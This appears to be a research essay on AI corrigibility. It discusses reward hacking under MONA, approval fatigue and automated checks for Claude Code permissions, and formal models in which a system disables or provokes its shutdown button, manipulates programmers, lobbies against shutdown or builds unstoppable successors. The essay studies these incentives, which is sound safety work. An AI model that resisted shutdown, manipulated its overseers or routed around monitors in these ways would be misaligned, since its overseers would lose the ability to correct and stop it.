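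The third test was a small grid game in which the player should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the released data, that a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

Perfect approval isn't available outside such a game, so Heath replaced it with a simple model trained to predict good and bad play. The best version still never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time, and a player that rarely succeeds has little opportunity to cheat. This was also a small pilot, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work.

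Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well. MONA therefore doesn't prevent flattery, or code that just contains the expected answers to the tests, because these are rewarded within one step. The overseer only has to judge one step at a time, which is usually easier, but the kind of search that defeats a veto can still defeat this judgment.

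The approval also has to be a forecast. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the model went back to signalling nationality. Hindsight helped in the work of Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbot became more honest when its evaluators saw how the purchase turned out before they rated it, but that case involved a different kind of cheating. Hindsight exposes a false claim about a television, because the customer ends up with the wrong one, but it rewards a hidden signal about nationality, because the signal improves the measured result.

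Using MONA means giving up strategies that people would not have approved in advance. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They proposed the method for later systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacking in those systems.

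They also advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may mean very small steps for a very capable system. Software can supply all these approvals during training, but a person has to give each one when humans hold a veto over a working agent.

### Hundreds of approvals a day

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have been able to veto its individual actions. In manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the figure for August 2026 was 97%.

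A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

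The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative. Testers who got through many prompts may also have been hastier. Even so, the rate is far from the imaginary judge's 99%. Suppose a developer sees 200 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a 250-day working year, the developer would see 50 dangerous commands and, if as attentive as the testers, approve about 43 of them. Spending 30 seconds on every prompt would take 100 minutes a day.

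Many users stop answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

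These problems also limit what a system can learn from a user's approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user could reverse the action, which would at least direct the user's attention to the decisions that matter most.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure doesn't measure how much danger they catch, but it suggests that they read the plans. That is a reason to save the human veto for a few large decisions. But a user who approves a plan hasn't seen every command the agent will use to carry it out.

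Anthropic's "auto mode" uses an automated check for routine decisions, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a human. At a 17% miss rate, an agent that tried three equally dangerous commands would get at least one through 43% of the time, if the misses were independent. Anthropic tells Claude to respond to a refusal by looking for a safer approach rather than a way around it, which should make such repeated attempts less common.

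*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and opaque automated review. Rules users set in advance may not fit later situations. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

As users gain experience, they seem to rely less on vetoing an agent's actions in advance and more on interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the rate at which they interrupt the agent rises from about 5% of its work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to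 mean that newcomers check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

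## Why a system with a goal may interfere with its stop button

People who let an agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong rely on a stop button instead of a veto. Russell's coffee robot could gain by disabling the button, or by getting people to press it if it valued shutdown too highly. Soares and colleagues modeled both failures in a small mathematical model in *Corrigibility*, which later work on the shutdown problem has extended and disputed.

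### Three steps and five requirements

In the model, the system takes a first action. Its programmers then choose whether to press the button, and the system observes their choice before taking a second action, which can be to shut down. Because the system can estimate how likely a press is after each possible first action, it can choose that action partly for its effect on whether the programmers press the button.

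The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, Uₙ, is their first attempt to state what they want, and they don't fully trust it. The shutdown one, Uₛ, gives a high number to shutting down and a low number to anything else. The simplest way to combine them is to switch from one to the other when somebody presses the button:

U = Uₙ if the programmers leave the button alone

U = Uₛ if they press it

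Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the combined function U:

1. It gives the system an incentive to shut down when the programmers press the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause a press, whether the system presses the button itself or gets someone else to.
4. It gives an incentive to build successor systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
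5. Apart from that, the system maximises Uₙ.

A machine whose only goal was to sit idle would meet the first four requirements, so the difficulty comes from also requiring useful work.

The button stands in for the broader aim of corrigibility. A fully corrigible system would also avoid deceiving its programmers, and would repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to build real systems with this kind of button. They also took Uₛ as given, although a safe shutdown is hard to define. For example, a system constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it instantly let go of its heavy machinery.

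### How much shutdown should be worth

Adding 5 to the utility of every outcome left the coffee robot's choice unchanged, but adding it only to the utility of shutdown can change a system's choice, because it raises the value of shutdown relative to carrying on.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, and there is a 0.2 chance that the programmers will press the button if the system leaves it alone. The system can also interfere, either by disabling the button or by provoking a press. Either method always works and costs 1. If shutting down after a press is worth s, the expected utilities are:

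EU(leave the button alone) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × s = 8 + 0.2s

EU(disable the button) = 10 − 1 = 9

EU(provoke a press) = s − 1

Disabling the button beats leaving it alone when 9 > 8 + 0.2s, that is, when s < 5. Provoking a press beats leaving it alone when s − 1 > 8 + 0.2s, that is, when s > 11.25. Between those values, the system does best to leave the button alone.

Theorem 1 of *Corrigibility* generalises the lower limit. If an action makes a press less likely but causes some loss on the task, the system will still prefer it when the value of shutdown is low enough. Theorem 2 shows that a high enough value of shutdown likewise makes the system prefer an action that makes a press more likely. Soares and colleagues count the loss only if the button stays unpressed. In the example, an action that guaranteed a press would then lose nothing, so the upper limit would fall to 10, while the lower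 limit would stay at 5.

They add that an action can fit the mathematical description without being manipulative. For example, programmers who see a system spend extra effort on making a successor obey shutdown commands might be less inclined to press the button.

If the system loses c by interfering, the safe range runs from 10 − 5c to 10 + 1.25c.

| Cost of interfering | System disables the button if shutdown is worth less than | System provokes a press if shutdown is worth more than |
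|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11.25 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10.63 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10.13 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 10.01 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

When interfering takes no effort, only a value of exactly 10 is safe. Interfering will probably take less effort as systems become more capable, so a setting that was safe for one model may be unsafe for the next.

The value of finishing can also change while the system works. Suppose its designers set the value of shutdown at 10, and the system then discovers a way to make the task worth 12. Leaving the button alone is now worth 11.6. If interfering subtracts 1 from the task's value, disabling the button is worth 11, so the system still leaves it alone. If interfering subtracts only 0.1, disabling the button is worth 11.9, so the system disables it. Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, utility indifference, adjusts the value of shutdown to keep it equal to the value of finishing,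 but it can fail in other ways.

The system's incentive to disable the button also grows with the chance that someone will press it. With a 0.02 chance, the system in the original example would disable the button only if shutdown were worth less than −40. With a 0.9 chance, it would do so for any value below about 8.9. A long record of good behaviour while nobody intended to press the button is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave when a programmer is about to press it.

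### Penalties for manipulation

Designers could discourage interference with a larger penalty, subtracting 20 from the system's utility whenever it blocks the button, deceives its programmers or builds a successor that has no button. In the example, this raises the utility lost by interfering from 1 to 21 and widens the safe range to between −95 and 36.25, which looks ample.

But the range is that wide only if the penalty covers every method of interfering. If the system finds a method that the penalty doesn't cover, and loses 1 by using it, the safe range shrinks back to between 5 and 11.25.

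Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing deception encourages a system to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose a system knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. It benefits if they believe they made no mistake, and the penalty doesn't remove that benefit. The system therefore has a reason to search for unusual ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside their definition of deception. Even if the programmers expect the search to fail, they have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare adding the penalty to discovering that a toaster will burn the bread and adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

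The argument against relying on penalties is convincing, because a system that searches for loopholes can get around a penalty much as it gets around a veto. But penalties are still useful as a backup, even in a well-designed system. They can stop the methods their designers thought of, which may be most of the methods a limited system could find.

No utility function in *Corrigibility* met all five requirements. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) meets all of them except the one about successors, for which the paper offers an extension.

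### Thornley's three theorems

The 2015 theorems apply to systems that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024) proved similar results in *The shutdown problem* from more general assumptions about an agent's preferences. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero does not pose this problem, because it does not represent the fact that people can switch it off and could not stop them if it did.

In his First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and to cause one if it prefers shutting down. Even a slight preference is enough, as in the bottom row of the table above, where interfering has no downside for the agent.

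An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that this is difficult for a useful agent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long run. Because it prefers 4 facts to 3 in long runs, it must also prefer 4 in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of short and long runs are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference that could lead it to interfere with the button.

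Interfering usually takes time or computing power, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes interfere anyway. Suppose the agent would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now and nothing at the next step. Suppose also that it is indifferent to having an idle step before shutdown. It then prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 facts now and shutting down before the next step, so it would give up 50 facts to prevent that shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

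The theorems rest on these assumptions:

| Assumption about the agent | Theorems that need it |
|---|---|
| Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer | All three |
| If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | All three |
| It can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or valuing them equally | Second, Third |
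| It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next | First |
| It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | First |
| It doesn't mind how probability is divided between prospects it values equally | First |
| It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows | First |
| It is indifferent between histories with the same success at each step and the same time of shutdown | Third |
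| It will sometimes give up something now for more later | Third |

Thornley treats the list as a guide for designers, who can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if the agent breaks at least one assumption. He went through the assumptions and found none for which it was clear both that a useful agent could learn to break it and that breaking it would help. For example, an agent that didn't think one step ahead would break an assumption but would hardly be useful. He has since worked on agents that can't compare some pairs of prospects and so have no preference about how long they run.

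Thornley doubts that training the agent to dislike tampering with the button would give enough assurance. An agent rewarded for not blocking a person's way to the button might learn only to avoid blocking it itself. It could still build a decoy button, make threats or get another agent to do the blocking.

The dislike could also be too weak. Suppose it subtracts 3 from the value of disabling the button, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone presses the button. If the task is worth 10, disabling the button brings an expected gain of 2, so the agent leaves it alone. If the agent later meets a task worth 100, the expected gain is 20 and the dislike no longer stops it. Training therefore has the same difficulty as written penalties, and also nobody can read off what the agent has learned.

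### Goals that fit the training equally well

Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end. The training levels were equally consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply this idea to shutdown. They consider every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and assume the agent is equally likely to learn any of them. They then place the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it encountered in training. It can shut down, which ends the run, or carry on through other new states.

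The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a goal gives 5 for shutting down and 0.1 for each visit to a certain room. The agent can keep returning to the room, and with later visits discounted, all the visits together count as 20. The room is therefore worth 2, and the agent shuts down if nothing else is worth more than 5. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 100 and shutdown worth 0.1, so the agent keeps running. Training never included shutdown or the room, so both goals fit the training equally well.

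If there are n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. The system therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. That is 90% with 9 rooms and 99% with 99 rooms.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and call for research into how likely they are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is chosen at random from the compatible set, that future rewards count heavily, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that expected negative rewards from continuing would have a reason to stop. The random choice matters most, because without it the proportion of goals that lead an agent to avoid shutdown would not be the probability that the agent does so.

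### Thorstad's reply

*ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a way of testing how models respond to shutdown requests, still cites these theorems among the reasons to expect the problem to be hard. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems support warnings of catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. He asks whether it is hard to design a competent system that would obey a request to stop when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

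He first points out that a request to shut down, especially an urgent one, is evidence that carrying on will end badly, so the system should raise its estimate of that risk.

In a hypothetical case, finishing a task is worth 10, a disaster −100 and shutdown 0. If the system estimates a 0.1% chance of disaster, carrying on is worth about 9.9. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 20%, carrying on is worth −12, so the system prefers to shut down. Thornley's First Theorem still applies, but it now implies that the system will help the programmers press the button.

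This depends on the system counting the disaster as bad and believing that the people know something it doesn't. The coffee robot wouldn't change its choice because of a warning about harm outside its objective. A system certain that the risk was still 0.1% would also carry on.

Thorstad also argues that a system may care about the request to stop itself. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system might prefer to continue when nobody objects and to stop when somebody does. Such a system violates Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering. Thornley's doubts about training in this preference would matter less if the system already respected human wishes in general. Thorstad says that his dog doesn't always obey him, but that imperfect obedience is a long way from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

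Concern for people's welfare would not be enough, however. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a system that is certain of its goal and sees no chance that its overseers could correct a mistake. Suppose it maximises the total welfare of a million people, ten of whom can switch it off. If everyone has equal welfare, neutralising those ten would reduce the total by only 0.001%, even if it destroyed all their welfare. The goal rules out killing everyone but does little to protect the few who hold the override. Clark accepts that the argument fails if the system expects its overseers to catch its errors, the kind of belief Thorstad thinks a request should produce.

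Thorstad argues, against Krakovna and Kramar, that training shapes behaviour even in situations it never included. Someone who has never seen an albino snake still knows not to steal an unattended one. If all goals compatible with its training were equally likely, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at best an even chance of leaving the albino snake alone. Thorstad says leading AI systems generalise far better than that, though he supports including more shutdown requests in training.

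Thorstad also objects to counting goals at all. Krakovna and Kramar build on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that most ways of shuffling rewards among states favour keeping options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would go to Dreamland, so designers would have an easy fix.

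If a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them similarly, as a defender could reply, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. This is a serious objection to estimating probabilities by counting states, but it doesn't affect the 2015 theorems or Thornley's, which start from what a particular agent prefers.

### From an incentive to a prediction

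Even if staying on would help a system, it may not try to stay on. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that the odds of it making choices that promote its survival are no better than even, though it would be biased towards choices that leave more options open later. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting behaviour.

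Clark replies that random desires are beside the point, because an early shutdown interferes with any goal that takes time to achieve. But he concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size isn't enough to make a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they maintain that a smart AI able to stop its developers from changing its goals would, by default, stop them.

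To use the theorems as a forecast, their defenders need to show that trained systems come close to meeting the assumptions, that a system will gain much more than it loses by interfering with its stop button, and that any respect it has for human requests will be too weak to stop it. Applying Krakovna and Kramar's result to trained systems also requires evidence about which goals training produces.

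Thorstad needs evidence that a system will still respect requests when the stakes are high and it is confident that the people making them are wrong. To support the view that language models understand morality, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. It said no and gave sensible reasons. That shows the model can recognise a terrible plan, but a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the means and a strong incentive. Experiments on shutdown test behaviour more directly, though the main one he discusses involved maths problems, where carrying on would do no significant harm.

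The burden of proof depends on what the argument is used for. Someone who predicts that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that the system will resist being stopped, and Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show this. An engineer who plans to rely on a stop button needs evidence that the system won't interfere with it, and gaps in the argument that it will interfere don't provide that evidence.

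## Paying the system exactly what a shutdown costs it

In utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, the system itself calculates how much shutdown must be worth to equal the value of continuing to run. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, Armstrong's report contained the first technical proposal for solving any part of the problem of making AI systems accept correction.

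Armstrong's design adds an offset to the utility of shutdown. The offset is the most utility the system could expect from its normal goal minus the most it could expect from its shutdown goal. If finishing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, the offset is 7, so the system gets 10 whether or not someone presses the button. The offset is a number in the utility function, not a reward that anyone delivers, and it removes the system's incentive to cause or prevent a press.

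However, an offset goes out of date. If the task is worth 12 by Tuesday, Monday's offset will be 2 too small. On Monday, a system that simply recalculates the offset each day will rate switching to a different offset on Tuesday as worse than keeping the current one, so it has a reason to tamper with its own code. In their 2015 version, Soares and colleagues wrote the calculation into the utility function, with a separate correction for each action the system might take.

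### The correction term

As before, Uₙ is the normal utility function and Uₛ the shutdown one, and a is the system's first action:

U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button

U = Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

E[Uₙ | no press, a] is the system's expected normal utility if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. Adding this amount after a press makes up for what the system loses by stopping, and subtracting the expected shutdown utility removes any gain from stopping. The system therefore has no reason to prevent or cause a press.

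After a press, the two shutdown terms cancel on average and leave E[Uₙ | no press, a]. That is also what the system expects without a press, so the probability of a press drops out:

EU(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a]

Take the earlier example, in which the task is worth 10, interfering subtracts 1 from it, and there is a 0.2 chance of a press if the system leaves the button alone. Let shutdown by itself be worth 0, a value at which the uncorrected system would disable the button. With the correction:

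EU(leave the button alone) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0 + 10) = 10

EU(disable the button) = 9

EU(raise the chance of a press to 0.9) = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (0 + 9) = 9

The system leaves the button alone, and would do so even if interfering subtracted only 0.001. If the task later becomes worth 12, the correction rises too. The system still shuts down after a press, because its first action has already fixed the correction and it can now improve only how well it satisfies the shutdown goal.

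Removing the motive in this way has the same effect as giving the system a false belief. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the system sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a system that has only the normal goal and is sure nobody will press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain the equivalence with a bet. An agent certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because its bets can't change what it receives in that case. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also describes indifference as equivalent, in a certain sense, to "ignorance", a design in which the system acts as if shutdown could not happen.

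### A coin and a mechanical arm

If a system leaves futures in which its stop button is pressed out of its expected utility calculation, it can raise the result by causing the button to be pressed when things go badly. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the system gets a normal utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can either watch the coin or build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails.

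EU(watch) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

EU(build the arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction also gives the system 10. The system would therefore give up almost 5 units to build the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

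The system gains more from this trick when the good outcome is less likely. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1,000 units is normally worth 0.001. If the system arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, it values the ticket at 1,000. It would then spend nearly everything it had on a gamble that almost always ends in its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it.

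A system that wastes its budget on lottery tickets and then shuts itself down is a nuisance, but one that can't reach its own shutdown button is more dangerous, because it could commit itself to provoking its programmers into pressing the button after every setback.

The same arithmetic also gives the system a reason to prevent some presses. If somebody else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, no press means tails, and the system expects 0. Removing that arm raises its expectation to 5. Programmers can act like that arm without meaning to. Suppose a flawed normal goal rewards paperclips, and the system discovers how to turn a city into paperclips. The discovery is excellent news by the system's own goal, but it is also when the programmers are most likely to press the button. Soares and colleagues write that the system would then have an incentive to modify the programmers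 to alter that tendency. This failure doesn't need an unusual set-up, because sensible people's reasons for pressing a stop button will often be connected with how well the system thinks it is doing.

### Machinery that nobody can stop

The correction also removes any reason for the system to make its successors stoppable. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose the project has a utility of 10, and making the machinery halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button reduces that by 0.01. If someone presses the button and the machinery ignores it, the result is a disaster with a shutdown utility of −1,000.

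| | Machinery that halts | Machinery that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility without a press | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The system builds the machinery that nobody can stop, because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster, however large. It would not give up even 0.01 units of utility to prevent the disaster.

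Because the offset subtracts the shutdown utility, anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with finding this flaw in Armstrong's 2010 offset and gives the lesson as "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". A system that can rewrite itself would also have no incentive to keep its shutdown code. Soares and colleagues mention a later version by Armstrong that avoids this failure but still acts on false beliefs, and so takes bad gambles.

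The failure follows from the reasonable-sounding requirement that the system pursue its normal goal exactly as it otherwise would until somebody presses the button. A system with only the normal goal wouldn't give up 0.01 for stoppable machinery, so a system that behaves identically won't either. The system must therefore depart from its normal goal to some degree, but Soares and colleagues found it hard to say how much. They could not just require stoppable successors "at all costs", because the system might then use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

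The point from which designers measure the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework (2017)* considers a crude version that compensates a system with the value it would expect after reaching a place where people can press the button. Suppose it expects 8 at that point, but 9 if it takes a detour around the place. Once there, it is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but it has a reason to take the detour instead. The paper suggests compensating the system with the value it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

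### Asking what would have happened

Arbital describes a simple repair that gives the two goals fixed weights, for example 75% to normal utility given no press and 25% to shutdown utility given a press, whatever the real chance of a press. The system now has a reason to shut down properly. But it can still use the button to change how much weight it gives other events. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, the system can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, and it then plans as if the chance of a strike were 25%.

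Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual expectations would work better than conditional ones. A conditional expectation covers only futures in which the button is not pressed. A counterfactual expectation starts from what has actually happened and covers how things would have gone if the button had not been pressed. If the coin landed tails, it is still tails in the counterfactual, so the system gains nothing from the arm.

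Readers suggested versions of this repair when So8res (2014) announced the work on the forum LessWrong in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*. So8res is Soares's username, and FAI stands for friendly AI. One commenter, Karl, proposed that after a press, the bonus should equal the most the normal goal could still have earned, given everything the system had observed. The bonus would then be 0 after tails and 10 after heads, so watching the coin and building the arm are both worth 5, and the system won't build the arm if doing so lowers its expected value even slightly.

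Karl's system would still build unstoppable machinery, because it chooses its first action by the normal goal alone. Another commenter, lackofcheese, therefore gave the shutdown goal a fixed share in that choice. So8res tidied the idea into a form in which the system scores its first action like this:

score(a) = E[Uₙ | do(no press), a] + E[Uₛ | do(press), a]

The notation "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting the press signal from outside while leaving everything that led up to it unchanged. Now the machinery that halts scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, and the machinery that ignores the button scores 10 − 1,000 = −990.

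The size of the shutdown penalty now matters. As lackofcheese pointed out, a system might decide it had to take over the world to save it, and that making its army of helpers stoppable wasn't worth the risk of failure. If unstoppable helpers raised its normal utility by 2,000, a penalty of 1,000 would not deter it. He thought a well-designed shutdown goal could penalise larger failures more heavily, but the difficulty then lies in writing that goal.

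In the same discussion, Armstrong found another flaw. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and somebody offers the system a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of normal utility now and receives 2 if its press signal reads "no press". The system would accept and lose 1, because it values the deal as if the signal had been set to "no press", in which case it would gain 1. It would refuse if receiving the 2 units depended on whether people physically pressed the button, because the intervention changes the signal and not what people do. So8res agreed that the design was "blackmailable" and thought the obvious fix would be difficult and ugly.

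Carey and Everitt formally compare the conditional and causal versions, and credit the causal one to Jessica Taylor. They find that it keeps a system from building unstoppable helpers, as long as the system has some way to obey in the first place. But both versions rely on a system that is indifferent to the button leaving the human able to use it well. In their counterexample, manipulating the human brings the system a small extra reward and sometimes keeps her from requesting a shutdown she wants. Both kinds of system manipulate her. They don't do it to avoid shutdown, but they have no reason to hold back, and on average she does no better than if the system had shut down.

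The choice of counterfactual also depends on what people want the signal to do. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that gives out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to guests who wear them. A guest's appearance correctly indicates their age two times in three, and a human checks 1% of guests. The robot earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband and loses 1 if a human catches a wristband mistake. Its expected reward from a guest who looks too young is about 0.99 if it gives them a wristband and about 0 if it doesn't, so it gives wristbands to everyone.

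One remedy bases the drinks reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Selling a drink to someone who looks too young then has an expected value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the robot stops handing out wristbands to create customers. But the actual wristband no longer determines the reward. The same method would be useless for a stop button, because people need the actual press to control the system. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other remedy counts the drinks reward only for guests whom a human has checked, so the robot can't increase that reward by giving out more wristbands.

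### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tested corrections in a simulated car factory run by an agent that predicts the future perfectly. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1. By default, the public presses the button after six time steps, but the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

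Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever lobbying had any effect. When its lobbying was strong enough, the public never pressed the button during the 25-step run. Raising the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier one.

Holtman's correction is close to Karl's. When the public presses the button, the agent receives what the normal goal could still have earned from that moment, minus what the shutdown goal will earn from then on. With this correction, the agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. Calculating the correction from the moment of the press also avoids a division by zero in the 2015 formula, which occurs when an agent is certain of a press and has to calculate what it would expect given no press.

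Holtman also simulated a version of the coin example. The agent could make the usual 10 cars or take a gamble that would yield 20 if it won and 0 if it lost. After a loss, an arm would press the button.

| Chance of winning | No correction | Correction based on the 2015 formula | Holtman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 0.4 | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Refuses | Gambles | Indifferent |
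| 0.6 | Refuses | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The uncorrected agent is cautious because losing would also end petrol production early. Holtman's agent judges the gamble by its odds alone. It therefore has no reason to gamble at bad odds, but it still accepts a gamble at good odds, even though its own arm may end up pressing the button.

Holtman disputes part of the 2015 result on successors. Soares and colleagues modelled a utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so their system had no reason to protect it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world, where the agent can rewrite it, and proved that the agent then has a reason to keep its shutdown goal. This is because the correction subtracts what an agent with the proper shutdown goal would earn. For example, an agent with the proper goal would make ten electric cars per step and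 earn 10, while one with a corrupted goal might make ten petrol cars and earn −20. The corrupted agent would earn 30 less than the amount subtracted at every step, which the original agent counts as a loss.

This protects the agent's own goals but not the machines it builds. An unstoppable second assembly line lowers the reward even a faithful shutdown agent could get, so the subtraction shrinks to match, as in the construction example. Holtman's corrected agent was indifferent between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one. When he added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which the shutdown goal could not achieve a minimum result, the agent built the stoppable line. Applying only 90% of the correction also made the agent build the stoppable line, but it began to lobby a little.

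The penalty works only for harm that the shutdown goal measures. That goal counts finished petrol cars, so the agent has no reason to ensure that people can stop a production line that makes only petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can redirect, since their own plans may change. This is plausible for many tasks, but people can't necessarily stop a helper just because the agent that made it can redirect it.

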